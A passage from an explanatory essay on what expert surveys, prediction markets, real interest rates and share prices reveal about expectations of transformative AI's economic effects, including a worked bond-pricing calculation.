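The sample is also a reason for some caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the 69 as "leading economists", but only two came from the group reserved for well-known economists, and the participating economists were younger and less published than those invited. Participants did spend about eight hours each on the questions, and weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

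Perhaps the most useful result is Karger and colleagues' finding that experts' long-run forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued the reverse, that forecasters largely agree about the economics and disagree about whether such AI will arrive. If Karger and colleagues are right, these forecasts won't converge just because AI models improve.

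Other polls give similar but less precise results. In a 2025 poll by the Clark Center, which regularly surveys prominent economists, most respondents expected AI to help productivity but were unsure how much. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also predicted rapid AI progress but fairly flat economic variables, according to *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025).

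### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more trustworthy than survey answers. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Someone who expects to be six times richer in ten years has little reason to save today and a good reason to borrow. If enough people think this way, interest rates have to rise until borrowers want no more than savers will lend. The textbook version is

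r = ρ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%.

Fear of a catastrophe should also raise interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. Chow and his colleagues therefore expected rates to rise ahead of transformative AI, whether it turned out well or badly. Cunningham notes that rates had not risen as of October 2025, though he also finds asset prices hard to interpret.

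The test is good at detecting certainty but poor at detecting a modest chance. A bond that pays a fixed amount in 25 years is worth most to its owner if the break never comes, because that is when the owner is poorer and needs the money. With γ at 1, its price today is proportional to the average of 1/income. Without a break, that is 1/1.64, or 0.61. With the 10% chance from the earlier example, it is

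0.9/1.64 + 0.1/8.33 = 0.56.

The price falls by 8%, which over 25 years is only about 0.3 percentage points of extra interest a year. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

| Chance of the break | Rise in the 25-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 25% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |
| 100% | 6.5 points |

A higher γ doesn't help much. Even if the bond became worthless to its owner after a break, a 10% chance of a break could lower its price by only 10%, which would raise its yield by about 0.4 percentage points a year. Government borrowing, central banks and demand for safe assets can easily move real rates by that much.

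The theory also treats everyone as one person who shares in the growth. But a worker who expects AI to destroy her wages would save more, which pushes interest rates down. Rates could also rise for reasons other than expected growth, such as technology companies borrowing heavily to build data centres that never pay off.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth means larger future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. If γ is 1 and the profit share is constant, the two effects cancel exactly, so the stock market as a whole would be worth the same multiple of income with or without a break. A boom in AI shares may only mean that investors expect AI companies to take profits from other firms.

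Low real rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't think a break is likely within a couple of decades. But we can't tell from them whether the chance of a break is closer to 2% or 10%, and that difference changes mean income after 25 years by about half of today's income.
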